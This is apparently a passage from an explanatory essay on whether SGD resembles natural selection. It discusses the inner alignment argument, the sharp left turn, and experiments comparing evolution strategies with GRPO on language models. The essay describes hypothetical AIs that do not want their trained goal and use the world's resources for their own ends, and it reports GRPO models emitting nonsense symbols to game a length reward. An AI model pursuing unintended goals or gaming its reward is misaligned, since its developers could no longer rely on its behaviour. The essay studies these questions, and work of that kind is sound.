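Many other methods also fit the formula, which brings back nostalgebraist's complaint about triviality. The Price equation is an identity that holds for any population, and a formula that allows any metric, bias and noise excludes little. The formula is more useful as a checklist for comparing methods. Sourbut's model and mini-batch SGD have the same force, and with a smooth P_s they can have the same metric. Neither has a bias term, but they differ in the noise, which Sourbut did not examine.

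Grimmer asks what SGD would need in order to count as a simulation of asexual evolution, and derives the noise that a programmer must give it. Standard quantitative genetics suggests why this noise cannot be arbitrary. Chance differences in who reproduces shift a population's average traits at random, and the covariance of these shifts is G divided by the effective population size. G therefore affects both the response to selection and the noise. If arm and leg length have a genetic correlation of 0.8, their random changes also have a correlation of 0.8, whether or not any environment favours the combination.

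Grimmer finds that simulating evolution with Adam requires altering the algorithm itself as well as adding noise. The differences between optimisers that Sourbut had set aside therefore do matter, at least for this purpose.

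## What the result lends to arguments from human evolution about AI

Most people who cite evolution in debates about AI need human history to be a guide to what training will produce, and their arguments don't require mutation and SGD to have the same noise. Sourbut's theorem helps them less than its title suggests, because it supports one premise of the inner alignment argument and has almost no bearing on the sharp left turn.

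### Selecting for one thing and getting another

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the inner alignment argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection scored our ancestors on how well they passed on their genes.
2. It produced humans who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and who invented sucralose (a sweetener without calories) and contraception.
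3. Training an AI also keeps whatever raises a score, and nobody writes the intended goal into the system.
4. So an AI trained for a goal need not want that goal, and its makers may be unable to predict what it will want instead.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights determine its behaviour than they could learn about a person from a printout of their DNA. The danger is what such a system would do with power. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

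The theorem bears on the third step, because it shows that both processes increase a score through small local changes, with no lookahead. But the weaker conclusion, that training for a goal *need not* produce a system that wants it, doesn't require the theorem, because humans are a sufficient example whatever the mechanism. The stronger claim, that training will *probably* go wrong, depends on which of many equally high-scoring systems the process reaches, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

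Suppose, for example, that an animal judges a food's worth as w₁ × sweetness + w₂ × calories, and the right answer is twice the calories. In its environment, sweetness and calories are always equal, so its score depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the right answer. Gradient ascent from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). Mutation and selection move the weights in the same direction on average, but selection cannot act on the difference between them, so that difference drifts. If a typical mutation moves each weight by 0.01, then after 10,000 successful mutations about two thirds of lineages will have a sweetness weight between 0.3 and 1.7, even if selection has kept the sum at exactly 2.

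Suppose the animal then encounters sucralose, which has a sweetness of 1 and no calories. The correct rating is 0, but the animal produced by gradient ascent rates it 1, and the evolved lineages disagree with one another. If gradient ascent had started at (0, 2), it would never have moved, and the animal would have rated sucralose correctly. The starting point and drift determine how the animal treats the new food, and a theorem about the average direction of change doesn't cover either of them.

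In the review of his post, Sourbut guessed that the mathematics "sort of shores up" the conclusion that selecting for systems that achieve something does not necessarily produce systems that want it. He had never thought that conclusion needed support, and he doubted that a proof would sway people who reject it. For more specific predictions, such as how a network will generalise, he expects direct evidence about networks to override the analogy with evolution quite easily. He would still use the analogy as a starting point where no such evidence exists yet.

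### How much the analogy predicts

Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, has listed phenomena that stochastic gradient descent and natural selection share. A model can overfit its training data, much as a species can adapt to one niche and do badly outside it. A network trained on one task and then another often loses what it learned for the first, and species lose structures that a new environment makes useless. Models trained to resist inputs designed to fool them generally perform worse overall, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics.

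The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied that an analogy's fit with known facts is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. Kwa had also compared the best learning rate with the best mutation rate, and 1a3orn pointed out that engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which evolution does not seem to do. Kwa answered that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so someone clever could have predicted the engineers' practice. This answer is ingenious, but it rather supports 1a3orn's point, because Kwa fitted the analogy to the fact only after 1a3orn had raised it.

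1a3orn's other, more fundamental objection is that what is simple for evolution may be very hard for SGD, and vice versa. A mutation can change how a protein folds, and through it how a brain develops, through millions of successive physical steps that add no computation to evolution's search. A network has to compute each output through a fairly short series of layers, so SGD favours solutions that fit into short circuits. Sourbut's model puts this whole difference inside f, which maps a genome to a score without describing the steps in between. Another participant in the discussion asked whether the route from parameters to behaviour might matter more for generalisation than gradient descent itself. If it does, we would learn little about what the two optimisers produce even from a perfect equivalence between them.

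1a3orn would rather compare networks with brains, which inspired convolutional networks for images and the practice of replaying old experiences during training. Sourbut would keep both the brain and evolution analogies.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers animal breeding a better analogy for training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do. He thinks that people who bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely succeed across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding might break down only at abilities far beyond that range. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that breeding controls only the traits that somebody checks. Tigers, for example, are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from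 green. Developers may likewise miss traits in AI systems, which can vary along many more dimensions than dogs or humans. A critic objected that networks are biased towards simple functions, so those that pass a test are not an arbitrary sample of everything that could pass it.

Sourbut's theorem cannot settle whether SGD is more like natural selection or selective breeding, because f can be either success in the wild or a breeder's score. If anything, the theorem fits breeding better, because the proof requires a fixed standard, which a breeder can maintain but nature does not. Anyone who uses the theorem to connect SGD with natural selection therefore also connects it with breeding, and so with Christiano's more hopeful reading.

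### A fast learner inside a slow process

Soares described the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that AI systems will at some point start working very well far outside the domains they were trained on, and will reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't". He thinks their alignment will predictably fail to generalise along with their abilities. He presents this forecast as a summary of his view, not an argument for it, and much of the argument that others discuss comes from human evolution. Natural selection, a slow outer process, built brains that learn quickly. Human abilities then grew rapidly while genes hardly changed, and what people wanted did not move closer to reproduction. If SGD builds a fast learner inside an AI, the same could happen again.

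Sourbut's model has no inner learner. One can add a learner by defining f as the score a genome earns after its carrier has lived and learned. If f is still smooth, selection still climbs its gradient on average. But this holds whether or not the carrier learns, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a fast learner or a sudden jump. Sourbut lists within-lifetime learning and cultural accumulation among his models' omissions.

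Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the jump in human capabilities had a cause specific to evolution. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning dies with them. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Once humans could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, the jump happened because humans began to pass on more of what they learned, not because their brains suddenly became more general.

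AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than spreading it over billions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they then delete. Pope notes that researchers have tried two-level training. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work matched its performance with almost all of the inner loop removed.

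This is a strong case against using human history as evidence for a jump of that size. It is weaker as reassurance, because Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast if AIs contribute to AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects such a takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance, and he expects alignment techniques to carry over. Somebody worried about the sharp left turn could accept everything he wrote about evolution and dispute only those expectations.

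Steven Byrnes takes a position of that kind in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees that human evolution is not a great analogy and proposes a replacement, which he finds both reassuring and concerning. People disagree about whether abilities generalise further than alignment or the reverse, and Byrnes attributes part of this disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side imagines the AI having. He ends up mostly pessimistic. The argument for a sharp left turn can therefore be made without the analogy that made it famous, and that version would not depend on Sourbut's theorem.

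### What corresponds to the genome?

Much of this dispute depends on which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI. One option matches the genome with a network's weights. Within-lifetime learning then corresponds to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from its prompt while its weights stay the same. The other matches the genome with the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate and the reward model (a network that scores the AI's answers). 1a3orn expressed this view by writing that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". On this view, within-lifetime learning corresponds to SGD itself.

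If 1a3orn is right, the theorem compares the wrong pair, because natural selection corresponds to the developers' search for better training settings and SGD corresponds to whatever the brain does when it learns. On this view, people like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them. Evolution could influence that only indirectly, through genes, whereas a developer chooses what to reward. Pope uses the same mapping against the second step of the inner alignment argument. Pope argues that each person learns from scratch, so ancestral and modern people are more like separate training runs than like one finished system before and after deployment.

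In an exchange with Sourbut, another commenter argued that SGD lets developers shape a network's circuits directly. Sourbut thought this was much too strong. When developers train an AI on human feedback, they usually train a reward model first and then use it to train the AI, which makes the link between their aims and the AI's habits somewhat less direct. Before that method existed, he often mapped the genome to the network's weights. He considers both mappings loose, though not baseless.

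Matching the genome with the weights keeps the theorem relevant, and it also makes Pope's bottleneck seem less specific to evolution. A language model normally loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, as an animal loses what it learned when it dies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that chatbots such as ChatGPT work around this by keeping notes on their users. The parallel with culture is partial, because SGD has already stored most of what the model knows in its weights, whereas a newborn animal still has most of its learning to do. So neither mapping fits well enough to support a forecast by itself.

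### Training language models by evolution strategies

There is a more direct way to find out whether the choice of optimiser matters, which is to train the same model with both kinds. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, evolution strategies (ES), uses no backpropagation. In each round a computer makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores them all. It then changes the original model by

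Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how far that copy scored above or below the average (in standard deviations), N is the number of copies and α sets the step size.

Despite its name, ES differs from Sourbut's process because no mutant replaces its parent. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that the original model keeps improving even during long stretches when every copy scores worse than it does. All-or-nothing selection would leave the model unchanged in such a round, but ES still makes progress because the less bad copies indicate which direction improves the score. When the team moved the model only towards the best copy, it improved less. Their analysis shows that the average ES step points along the gradient when the landscape is locally a tilted plane. ES therefore shares the theorem's conclusion but not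 its mechanism. This makes it a fair test of whether two methods that follow the slope on average end up in the same place, though it is poor evidence of what natural selection would do.

The usual gradient-based alternative to ES is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. ES scored higher on all seven models, for example 60.5% against 32.5% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The margin does not look robust, because results for GRPO on the 1.5-billion version vary widely between studies. Qiu and colleagues got at most 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 56.4% and found ES slightly behind at 53.0%. The gap between the two teams' GRPO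 results is larger than the gap between ES and GRPO in either study.

Models with similar accuracy can have very different weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn. By the end, ES had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO. Most of that movement was drift of the kind in the sucralose example, in directions that hardly affect the score. They predict that the squared length of the drift is α²dT/N, for d parameters and T rounds. With their settings and 400 rounds, this gives a length of about 173, and they measured 173.0. Accuracy does not collapse anywhere on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions, so the two seem to lie far apart in one broad region of good solutions.

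Studies disagree about whether the drift does harm. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under ES, that score fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after Countdown performance levelled off, while under GRPO it stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller effect that depended on the test. General knowledge scores fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO, but instruction-following scores rose by 2.2 under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

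Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting, because Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 training examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 per task. With more data, Ba and colleagues found that ES still moved the weights over 40 times as far as GRPO, yet largely preserved other abilities. They trained three models on school mathematics, then gave each model 32 attempts at each question from five other tasks. For all three models, the average chance of at least one correct answer rose after ES and fell after GRPO. On a set of hard science questions, for example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 90.4% to 95.5% with ES and to 88.4% with GRPO. However, GRPO usually improved first-attempt accuracy more, and ES slightly lowered the largest model's average. That model may have kept some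 of its other abilities simply because it learned little from ES.

Kwa listed forgetting among the things that evolution and training have in common. These experiments suggest that how much a model forgets, and what it forgets, depend on the optimiser and the amount of data, neither of which can be inferred from the shared gradient.

Qiu and colleagues report the result closest to the worry about unintended behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. If asked for a primary colour, a model could score perfectly with "Red" or with any three symbols. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with ES produced no nonsense in four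 runs at each of two settings, even without the penalty.

Qiu and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that this is because ES raises the average score of many nearby models, and a trick that works for one set of weights often fails for its neighbours. If so, the noise that disappears in Sourbut's small-mutation limit explains the difference. ES would still not filter out a trick that worked after small changes to the weights. Producing nonsense of the right length is also not a failure of inner alignment in the strict sense, because it satisfies the reward as specified.

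All these models had also learned language through gradient descent with backpropagation before ES adjusted them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a language model trained from scratch without backpropagation, but it has only six layers and predicts text one character at a time, so it is much too small for us to learn anything about goals from it.
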